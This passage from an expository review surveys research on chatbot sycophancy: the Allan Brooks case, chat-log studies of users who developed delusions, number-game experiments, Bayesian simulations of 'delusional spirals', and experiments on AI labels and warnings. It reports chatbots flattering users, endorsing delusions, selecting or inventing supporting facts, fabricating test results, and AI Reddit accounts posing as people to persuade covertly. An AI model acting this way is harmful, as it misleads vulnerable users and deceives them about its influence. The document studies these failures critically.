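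Milton reports that Brooks had realised his earlier questions to Gemini were leading. Hill and Freedman give a different explanation, that Gemini saw the whole story at once rather than piece by piece. They gave Gemini and another chatbot, Claude, excerpts from the original conversation and asked for the next reply, and both went along with Brooks much as ChatGPT had. This supports their explanation, but they did not vary the wording of his question, so its neutrality may also have helped.

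One case can't show how much ChatGPT contributed, because nobody knows what Brooks would have believed after talking to a more sceptical chatbot. He was also sleeping badly and using more cannabis than usual. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

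In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across many such conversations. They collected the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used.

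The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 kinds of message. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well it matched each definition. For most definitions, the researchers counted scores of 7 or more as a match. By this method, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages summarised what the user had said, and 37.5% described the user or ideas in the chat as highly significant. One chatbot praised "the architectural shift you've just articulated" and compared it to intellectual property worth billions.

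Both percentages may be too high. In the researchers' check of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with those of human raters 77.9% of the time. Among the 280 messages picked at random, the model found a match in 49, but a majority of human raters found one in only 25. The check pooled all 28 definitions, so it doesn't show how far off either percentage is.

The sample limits the study more than the labelling does. The researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how often chatbots send such messages to ordinary users, or that the messages caused the harm. Good tutors also summarise what students say, and without logs from people who came to no harm, the study can't show whether 36.3% is unusual. Two of the 19 people account for nearly half of the messages, so the overall percentages depend heavily on their chats.

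The logs differ in who had the first idea. One user became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics and built further theories on it. In another log, the chatbot created a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", and the user then helped develop it. A third user believed they had invented a way to see into the future, an idea based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics.

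In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 such users to estimate whether the user or the chatbot kept the false beliefs going. They measured how well each delusional message predicted later ones. A delusional message from the user made the chatbot much more likely to reply with one, but this effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on what it wrote, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. These estimates rely on the order of the messages, not on an experiment, so a cause outside the chat, such as a run of sleepless nights, could account for part of the pattern.

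Some newer models endorse delusions less often. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of models excerpts from 18 of these users' chats and had each model write the next reply. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional content 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4's rate rose when the excerpts included more of the earlier conversation, so a test with short excerpts probably makes a model look safer than it would be in a chat as long as Brooks's.

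### Additions that sound like summaries

The 36.3% includes only summaries that added no new content, so it leaves out the messages most likely to confuse people about whose idea it was. Moore, Anthis and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased a user's remark, extended it and then told the user how important it was, but did not count how often this happened.

The resident's chatbot did the same when it credited her with the point about deliveries. She would have recognised the point about the shops as hers and accepted the one about deliveries along with it. To spot the addition, she would have had to compare the reply with what she had typed, and she had little reason to do so when the reply seemed to agree with her. The wording of such replies doesn't reveal additions either. One chatbot in the study began a message with "You've essentially outlined a system that", which could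 introduce either a faithful summary or an invention.

She might plausibly remember her remark and the chatbot's reply later as a single thought of her own, but no experiment has tested this. The nearest evidence points the other way: Zindulka and colleagues' participants claimed fewer of their own ideas when the chatbot had written the sentences. But that chatbot wasn't instructed to tell participants that the ideas were theirs. An experimenter could have a chatbot give every participant the same addition, introduced with "you've pointed out" for half of them and "I would add" for the rest, and ask a week later who had thought of it.

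### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can also make a person too sure of an idea that really is her own. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 guessing game. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them, which in this version was that all three numbers must be even.

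A player may well guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. Suppose she tells the chatbot her guess and it gives her 8-10-12 as another example. The new numbers fit her guess, so she feels surer of it. But they also fit the real rule, and if the chatbot chose them to match her guess, she would have seen numbers like these whichever rule was true, so they don't help her tell which one is.

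She mistakenly treats 8-10-12 as a random example of the rule. If the game uses only the even numbers from 2 to 20 and allows repeats, there are 1,000 possible triples, and only 8 of them go up by two.

| Chance of seeing 8-10-12 | If the rule is "even, going up by two" | If the rule is "all even" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot picks at random from the rule | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chatbot picks to fit her guess | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |

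If she thought the two rules equally likely and believes that the chatbot picks triples at random, she should now favour the wrong rule by 125 to 1, which makes her more than 99% sure. But the chatbot picked triples to fit her guess, so she should still be only 50% sure. A random even triple such as 14-6-20 would have ruled out her guess.

Batista and Griffiths put this in general terms. Write h for a possible rule, p(h) for how likely the player thinks it is, and d for the example she sees. By Bayes' rule, her new belief p(h | d) is proportional to p(d | h) × p(h). This is the right calculation if d comes from the true rule, and over many examples it leads her to the truth. A chatbot that confirms her guess h* draws d from p(d | h*) instead. If players choose their guesses in proportion to their beliefs, then averaged over all players and examples,

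E[p(h | d)] = p(h)

If everyone starts 90% sure of "going up by two" and 10% sure of "all even", about 90 players in 100 will guess the first rule and 10 the second. Most of the 90 become surer of the wrong rule and most of the 10 become surer of the right one, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

The player reasons correctly from a false assumption about where the examples come from, so the argument does not require her to be gullible or to favour her own ideas. But a user might suspect that the chatbot is just agreeing with her, a possibility that Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

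### Five versions of the guessing game

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to each play three rounds with one of five versions of a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. In each round, participants saw three numbers, made a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

| Version | How it chose examples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
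| Disconfirming | Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about examples, but told to praise the player's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction about examples or praise | 5.9% |

Between the first round and the last, participants' confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 points with random examples. Even among people who never found the rule, the confirming chatbot raised confidence by 10.5 points, so growing confidence did not mean that a player was getting closer to the answer.

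The results for discovery are less clear than those for confidence. Fewer people found the rule with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones (8.4% against 14.1%), as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.143). One possible reason for the weak result is that contradicting a guess does not always help much. The numbers 2-8-14 rule out "going up by two" but still fit "even numbers going up in equal steps", so a player can swap one narrow guess for another.

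The gap between the default chatbot and random examples is much too large to be chance, although the researchers had not planned that comparison as a main test. They also conclude that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one. For discovery, however, they counted differences of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is larger than either version's success rate, so the test provides little evidence that the two had similar discovery rates.

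People who saw random examples were also more likely to drop out. Of these, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming examples. If the people who dropped out were the ones most confused by the numbers, the random version would look more helpful than it was. But this could explain only a small part of the result. Even if 16.1% of the random group also gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the success rate would still be about 25%, four times that of the default chatbot.

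It is unclear why the default chatbot did so badly. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have learned in training that users reward agreement, or that it may have treated a participant's guess as a request for examples that fit it, in an ordinary attempt to be helpful. Participants did no worse with the version that praised them than with the default, so flattery was probably not the main problem.

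Mistakes were also easier to correct in the game than in Brooks's situation, because the researchers knew the rule and could supply fair examples of it. No one can do that for an unanswered question. The closest substitute is a test that the idea could fail.

### Influence without a target belief

The writing and shopping assistants each favoured a side, so researchers could look for a shift towards it. A chatbot that confirms guesses favours no side, because the user supplies the belief. If one resident suspects the street plan will ruin the shops and another suspects it will save them, the chatbot may make both more certain. Their average opinion would not change, so an auditor who compared group averages would find no influence.

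An auditor could test whether a chatbot strengthens what people already believe by scoring shifts in the direction of each person's starting opinion as positive and shifts away from it as negative. The chatbot has this effect if its users shift further in the positive direction than people randomly assigned to an even-handed conversation.

Testing the chatbot itself is easier. Batista and Griffiths note that a user who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", is likely to get a yes, as is a user who asks whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot that agrees with both is responding to the question rather than to facts about films. Users who think of this test can run it without an auditor, as long as they ask the two questions in separate chats.

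Asking users where their belief came from would be less useful, because a user who proposed the idea can truthfully say it was hers. The influence is still covert in one respect, since nobody tells her how the chatbot chose its evidence. But there may be no hidden purpose to disclose, and searching the system's instructions might reveal nothing suspicious.

### Discoveries that pass an outside check

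People without mathematical training now reach real results with chatbots, so a claim like Brooks's is not absurd in itself. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* (2026) describes how Liam Price, aged 23, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The model produced a proof from a single prompt. Price, who did not know the problem's history, sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, who alerted experts.

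One of them was Jared Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture himself. He found the raw proof poorly written, and an expert had to work out what it meant, but its central idea was correct and new to the problem. Lichtman and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, have since shortened the proof. Hill and Freedman had also asked Tao about Brooks's theory. Neither the formulas nor the programs persuaded him, and he said they mixed precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

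Other results can be checked with even less trust in anyone's judgement. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that certain maps built from polynomials can always be reversed, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The check confirmed that the map meets the conjecture's condition and sends three different points to the same place, so the map cannot be reversed.

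Brooks also had tests, but ChatGPT wrote them and reported the results, so they could not catch its fabrications. His confidence could not show whether he was right either, since people can feel the same sense of insight about wrong answers. Tao and Isabelle could have rejected the results they checked, regardless of what the chatbot claimed or its user believed.

Neither check depended on who thought of the result. Price says the proof came from ChatGPT, but it would also have passed if he had come to remember it as his own.

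## What a fully informed user could detect

The players in the number game did not know that the chatbot chose its examples to fit their guesses. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues used simulations to test whether knowing about sycophancy would protect a user who reasons perfectly. This knowledge protected her very well, but not completely. However, much of the danger depends on two restrictions in the simulation: the user could learn only from the chatbot, and she always had to tell it her opinion first.

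### A chatbot with two facts to choose from

Suppose the resident wonders whether closing the main street would hurt the shops, and in fact it would not. She starts undecided, at 50%, and discusses the question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, she says which answer she favours. In the model, her chance of naming an answer equals her confidence in it, so if she is 70% sure of harm, she says "harm" 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks up two facts, such as a rise in trade after a similar closure or a bakery that lost customers. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. The chatbot reports one of them, and she revises her belief.

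With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports the view the user has just expressed. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. At π = 0 it is impartial, and at π = 1 it is always sycophantic. It has no preferred answer, so it will support either view.

Bayes' rule determines how far each reply should move her. It is easiest to apply to odds:

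new odds of harm = old odds × P(reply if harm) / P(reply if no harm)

A fact that points to harm is 1.5 times as likely if the plan is harmful as if it is not (3/5 against 2/5). One such fact takes her from even odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60% sure, and a second takes her to 69%. A fact pointing the other way cancels one of them. If she sees twelve more facts for harm than against it, the odds reach 1.5¹², about 130 to 1, and she is just over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π.

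A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user without inventing anything. If she voices the false view, "harm", it can find a real fact that supports her unless both facts point the other way, which happens 36% of the time (0.6²). It therefore supports her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. If she voices the true view, it supports her 84% of the time.

Write p for her current confidence in the truth. The chance that the next reply points to the truth is then

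- 0.6 from an impartial chatbot
- p from one that always invents support when it needs to
- 0.36 + 0.48p from one that always selects but reports only real facts

The last two depend on p because the chatbot adapts its replies to her opinion, and those replies then change her opinion. At p = 0.5, the truthful but selective chatbot gives her a fact pointing to the truth 60% of the time, just as an impartial one would. Once p falls below about 0.29, its next reply is more likely to mislead her than to correct her. Three misleading facts at the start are enough to push p below that level.

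### Four simulations

Chandra and colleagues paired two kinds of user with two kinds of chatbot. A naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial, while an informed user knows it may be sycophantic. The table shows when each pair produced significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot did.

| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | From π = 0.1 upwards, reaching 50% at π = 1 | From π = 0.1 upwards, but less often |
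| Informed user | From π = 0.1 to 0.5, with the rate falling after 0.6 | From π = 0.2 upwards |

To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of falsehood alone, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled some naive users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every π above zero. False facts therefore mislead more naive users when they support the user's opinion.

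The size of the effect on naive users follows from the model's rules. The next table gives the chance that a user who starts undecided would ever become 99% sure of the false answer if the chat could go on indefinitely. Some of these figures would be lower over 100 rounds.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic (π) | May invent facts | Only real facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 3% | 1.3% |
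| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

It is unclear which row describes real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues take an estimate of 50–70% from SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues in which a challenger disputes a chatbot's answers to mathematical and medical questions. But SycEval counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, so a chatbot that corrects a mistake adds to the total. According to *PARROT* (2025), changes from wrong to right make up most of SycEval's rate of about 58%. The test also does not measure how often a chatbot selects facts to please someone.

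A newer figure is much lower but measures something different. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality. These are percentages of whole conversations, each of which may contain many replies.

The user's starting opinion matters even more than π. By the same rules, a chatbot that always invented support would convince a user who began 90% sure of the truth of the falsehood in only about one in 4,000 conversations, because she would nearly always voice the true view and the chatbot would agree. The model therefore explains how an undecided person becomes certain better than it explains how someone like Allan Brooks comes to believe something outlandish. He may have got there through many smaller claims that each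 seemed about as likely as not, but the model contains only one question.

### Learning how sycophantic the chatbot is

The informed user does not know π, so she starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply she revises her beliefs about the shops and about the chatbot together:

p(H, π | reply) ∝ p(reply | H, π, view voiced) × p(H, π)

Here H is the answer to the question about the shops. The fully informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, including whether it may invent facts, but she cannot tell which replies are sycophantic.

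A fully informed user gives less weight to the chatbot's agreement. Suppose she knows that an inventing chatbot is sycophantic half the time. When she says "harm", it will agree 80% of the time if she is right and 70% of the time if she is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies her odds of being right by only 1.14, and she would need 35 agreements in a row to be 99% sure. Disagreement is as informative as it would be from an impartial chatbot, because this one disagrees only when it is being impartial. One disagreement therefore cancels about three agreements.

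Being informed makes a large difference. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the scale of the published chart goes up to only 1.5% for informed users, compared with 60% for naive users. On average, informed users also estimated π fairly well. When it was high, they concluded that the chatbot was unreliable and stayed close to 50%, so they avoided the falsehood but didn't learn the truth.

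Moderate sycophancy is harder to recognise because the user can mistake it for being right. Suppose the resident keeps saying "harm". An impartial chatbot would agree with her 60% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong. But if she is wrong and the chatbot invents support in one reply out of three, it will also agree 60% of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4), so her record of agreements fits both explanations equally well. If it invented support in four replies out of five, it would agree 88% of the time, a rate no impartial chatbot would sustain for long whether she was right or wrong.

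A user can't detect a chatbot this way if it reports only real facts. Even if it always chooses the fact that better supports her false view, it agrees with her only 64% of the time, because sometimes both facts contradict her. If her view were true, she would expect 60% agreement. She would need about 1,200 replies to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart, and the simulated conversations had only 100. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is why truthful chatbots misled informed users more often than chatbots that invented facts.

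A second reason is probably that an informed user learns nothing from a chatbot that always invents support for her view, so she stops listening. She can still learn from a truthful chatbot that always selects supporting facts, because it is more likely to find one if she is right (84%) than if she is wrong (64%). She therefore keeps listening, and it occasionally misleads her.

These failures are rare because of Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability. If a Bayesian starts undecided and understands how the chatbot works, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. Because this limit applies to the average, sycophancy can still raise her risk at some values of π.

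Real people may not use this knowledge as well as an ideal user would. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks kept believing ChatGPT for a time even after he came to suspect it of sycophancy. They also cite research in which some people noticed a chatbot's sycophancy and accepted it, including one who described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how robust people can be. That claim seems too strong for the naive user, who takes every reply at face value, because a chatbot could not mislead a stubborn person who ignored it, though she would also learn nothing from it.

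### A prosecutor whose method the judge knows

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to a judge in an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) showed that one person can influence another's decisions by choosing what evidence to gather, even if the other knows exactly how and why the first person chose it.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor must report the full result of any investigation but can decide how to investigate. He designs an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent.

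Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when she sees an incriminating result, she puts the chance of guilt at 50% and convicts. She ends up convicting 60 people, although she knows only 30 are guilty. A fully revealing investigation would have led her to convict just those 30.

The judge has made no mistake in her reasoning. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with, and they do, because out of 100 cases she is 50% sure of guilt in 60 and certain of innocence in 40. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. Because she knows the method, the prosecutor can't make her less accurate, but he can still choose an investigation that brings many cases just up to the threshold at which she convicts.

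The simulations also count how many beliefs cross a threshold, here 99% certainty, and the selection of evidence can change that count while an informed user's beliefs remain sound on average. The comparison with the prosecutor and judge is otherwise loose. The prosecutor wants convictions whatever the truth, while the chatbot supports whichever view the user expresses. The judge knows the exact error rate, but the user has to estimate π. A judge who convicts at a 50% probability of guilt knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, whereas a user in a spiral is almost certain that she is right.

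### Evidence from outside the chat

The resident could also visit the shops, ask somebody else or word her question neutrally. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate any of these, so the predictions that follow are inferences from their rules.

Outside facts would help because they do not depend on what the user told the chatbot. If a naive user is almost sure of a falsehood and talks to a truthful chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, its replies mislead her 52% of the time and correct her 48% of the time. On average, they push her only slightly further from the truth, and one outside fact of the same quality for every five replies would offset that. If the chatbot always invented support for her belief, she would need five outside facts for every reply.

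A single decisive check could lower her confidence much more. The twelve facts give odds of 130 to 1, so one test result that is 130 times more likely if she is wrong than if she is right would bring her confidence back to 50%.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with different equations. They multiply the strength of the chatbot's echoing by the user's love of flattery to get a total feedback, a. The user's scepticism, r, pulls her back towards the middle. If she has no initial leaning, she can stay undecided as long as a is below 2r. When a is above 2r, any small leaning grows until she settles at one extreme.

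Strong enough evidence can reverse a false belief in this model too, but the user gets that evidence through the chatbot's internet searches. If the chatbot picks sources that match her belief, the evidence adds to the feedback instead of correcting it. Asking the chatbot for citations would therefore help her less than visiting the shopkeepers.

### A second source

Asking another chatbot would help only if the resident didn't give it the same opinion. If she says "harm" to two sycophantic chatbots, both will give her facts that support harm, and she may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Gemini also encouraged Brooks at first.

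The economics paper *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) found that when persuaders with directly opposed interests compete to influence someone, they typically reveal the whole truth. This result does not cover two chatbots that share the goal of pleasing the resident, because their interests are not opposed. Work reviewed in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) shows that the effect of competition also depends on what information each source can reveal.

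The user could give two chatbots opposite biases by telling one that she expects harm and the other that she expects none. If both are truthful, always sycophantic and looking at the same two facts, she will learn everything they know. When the facts conflict, each chatbot reports the one that fits what she told it. When both facts point the same way, both chatbots have to report that. But if the chatbots can invent facts, each will always support the view she gave it, and she will learn only that they are sycophantic.

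### Asking without revealing an opinion

In the model, the user cannot ask a question without voicing a view. She could come closest to neutrality by tossing a coin each round to decide which view to voice. A truthful chatbot would then give her a fact pointing to the truth 84% of the time after one result and 36% after the other. The average is 60%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, whatever the value of π. The coin would therefore remove the whole effect of selection, even for a naive user. If the chatbot invents facts, the coin would only make the false facts random, and random inventions also misled some users.

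Experiments with real chatbots suggest that neutral wording reduces agreement. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) gave three models 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and statements making the corresponding claims. AI graders found almost no sycophancy in replies to the questions, while replies to the statements scored about 24 percentage points higher. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

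In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the models. Tentative wording also swayed the models, which agreed more often with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?".

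Even a question with no stated preference can invite a particular answer. Parikh's models said yes 48% of the time when asked whether Luna was the better choice, but 31% of the time when the question also named the alternative. The tone of a conversation can also matter. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested how a model responded to opposite opinions on the same topics. Agreement fell from 93% to 5% when the researchers replaced a casual, friendly framing with a neutral one. These experiments measured the models' replies, so they do not show whether users who ask neutrally end up with more accurate beliefs.

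In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user would detect sycophancy far sooner by putting opposite views to the chatbot in separate chats than by waiting for suspicious agreement. Ghosh and colleagues also recommend this test. If the resident were right about harm and the chatbot were impartial, it would support "no harm" only 40% of the time when she tried that view. If she were wrong and the chatbot were truthful but always selective, it would support "no harm" 84% of the time. She would usually need about ten replies to tell these cases apart, compared with 1,200 if she only ever said "harm".

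In practice she would not know how often an impartial chatbot should agree with her, because nobody can tell her that each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. She could still compare the two chats and notice facts that appeared in only one of them. But once she is almost certain, she has little reason to try the other view. In the model, a user who is 99% sure voices the other view only once in 100 rounds.

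## Telling users about AI authorship or persuasive intent

The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations knew from the start how a chatbot might mislead her. Real users depend on someone to tell them, usually in a label or notice. The disclosure can be that an AI wrote the text, that the AI may be wrong or biased, or that the AI is trying to persuade them and by what method. In recent experiments on written arguments, labeling an AI as the author had almost no effect on how far people's opinions moved. Warnings about errors helped somewhat in a task with right and wrong answers, and disclosing the intent to persuade roughly halved a chatbot's influence.

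A notice can reduce how much people's opinions change and help them recognise influence, but it may do one without the other. Suppose the resident had read that her chatbot worked for the owner of the car park. She might have changed her mind less but still forgotten, ten days later, that the point about deliveries came from the chatbot. Or she might have recognised a sales pitch and still found it convincing.

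### Hidden AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not tell users that the accounts were automated. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive of 1,532 comments that the moderators later released.

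For each post, language models wrote sixteen replies, a model judged them against one another, and the software posted the winner after a random delay. To personalise some replies, other models first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

Readers on this forum knew that a comment's writer wanted to change their minds, but not that the writer was a machine or that it might have a profile of them. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience. In one, it wrote that it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. Readers would have learned from an AI label that such claims were invented, so the label would have been more informative here than on an argument without them.

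Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. The 33 accounts in the archive posted about 46 comments each, so if that range holds for all of them, between one in eight and one in four comments earned a delta. Users who awarded a delta knew the comment had changed their mind but were wrong about what kind of author had written it. The experiment can't show whether a label would have reduced the number of deltas, because none of the accounts was labeled.

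The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

### Labels that name an AI as the author

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans to read an AI-written message about one of four policies that people seldom discuss, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author.

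Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and the messages moved them by 9.74 points on average. Of those who saw an AI or human label, 92.0% believed it. But the AI label changed this average by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a sixth of the effect. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could be due to chance.

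The label gave many participants new information. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. If any effect came entirely from the people whose belief the label changed, the lower end of the interval would still imply that the label reduced how far they moved by less than 3 points.

The word "expert" complicates the result, because it may have added authority while "AI" took some away. A plain or sceptical label might work differently. Participants rated their support, their confidence, the message's accuracy and their willingness to share it. They also reported who they thought had written it, but the experiment did not measure whether they recognised the author's influence.

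Labels have had clearer effects on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence mainly because a camera recorded the scene, and an AI label removes that reason to believe it. A label doesn't weaken an argument in the same way, because an argument, such as the one that delivery vans will have nowhere to stop, is equally good whoever wrote it.

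### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

A warning about errors gives people a reason to check. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants pretended to be doctors and sorted tissue images. An image was positive or negative for an invented disease depending on whether it had more dark or light cells.

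An AI gave advice on the first 60 images and was wrong about all ten that had one particular mix of cells, such as 60% dark and 40% light. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI, which showed whether they had adopted its mistake. They had all learned and practised the sorting rule, so anyone who looked carefully could usually see when the AI was wrong.

In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a warning that AI systems are not infallible and "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

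| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

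The second experiment gives the clearest support for warnings, since warned participants made about half as many of the AI's mistakes as unwarned participants. In the first, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI's advice. In the third, the same warning as in the second hardly helped while the AI was giving advice. The warned group made fewer errors afterwards, but that difference was not significant.

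Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning also worked in the third experiment. They point out that, once the AI was off, unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never used it, while warned participants did not. But this does not show that warned and unwarned participants differed from each other. The results were in the same direction in all three experiments, so warnings probably help a little, though less reliably than the second experiment suggests.

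Participants in these experiments could respond to a warning by looking at the image again and comparing the colours. The resident cannot check in the same way whether deliveries matter more than cleaner air. If she reconsiders, she may find the chatbot's reasons convincing again.

Five of the later images in the experiments had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely than those who had not to sort these images in the direction of its mistakes. In the second, warned participants did so 59% of the time and unwarned participants 66% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was too small to reliably detect a benefit of less than about 15 percentage points, but the result fits the finding that warnings did not protect the opinions of people who wrote with a biased autocomplete.

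These experiments also measured whether people noticed the AI's errors. In the second, 93% of the warned group said they had, compared with 82% of the unwarned group. In the third, the figures were 85% and 81%. Noticing errors was not enough to avoid copying them. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, when it was actually 17%) but repeated its mistake most often.

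Participants had some idea of how much the AI had influenced them. Those who reported following its advice more also repeated more of its mistakes, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.58 in the three experiments. This may be because the advice appeared above each image, where participants could compare it with what they saw. Someone discussing a street plan with a chatbot seldom has a separate judgement to compare with its suggestions.

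Warnings can also make people distrust good advice. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model. In Vicente and Matute's own first experiment, participants sorted the other images about equally well regardless of what they had read about the AI. But people could sort most of these images correctly without help, so ignoring correct advice would have barely lowered their accuracy.

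### A notice that the chatbot wants to change your opinion

In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults took part in the experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot built on GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. They had chosen policies on which an earlier study had found relatively large shifts.

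One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the chat saying they would be talking to an AI, then a banner above and below the messages that read "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot."

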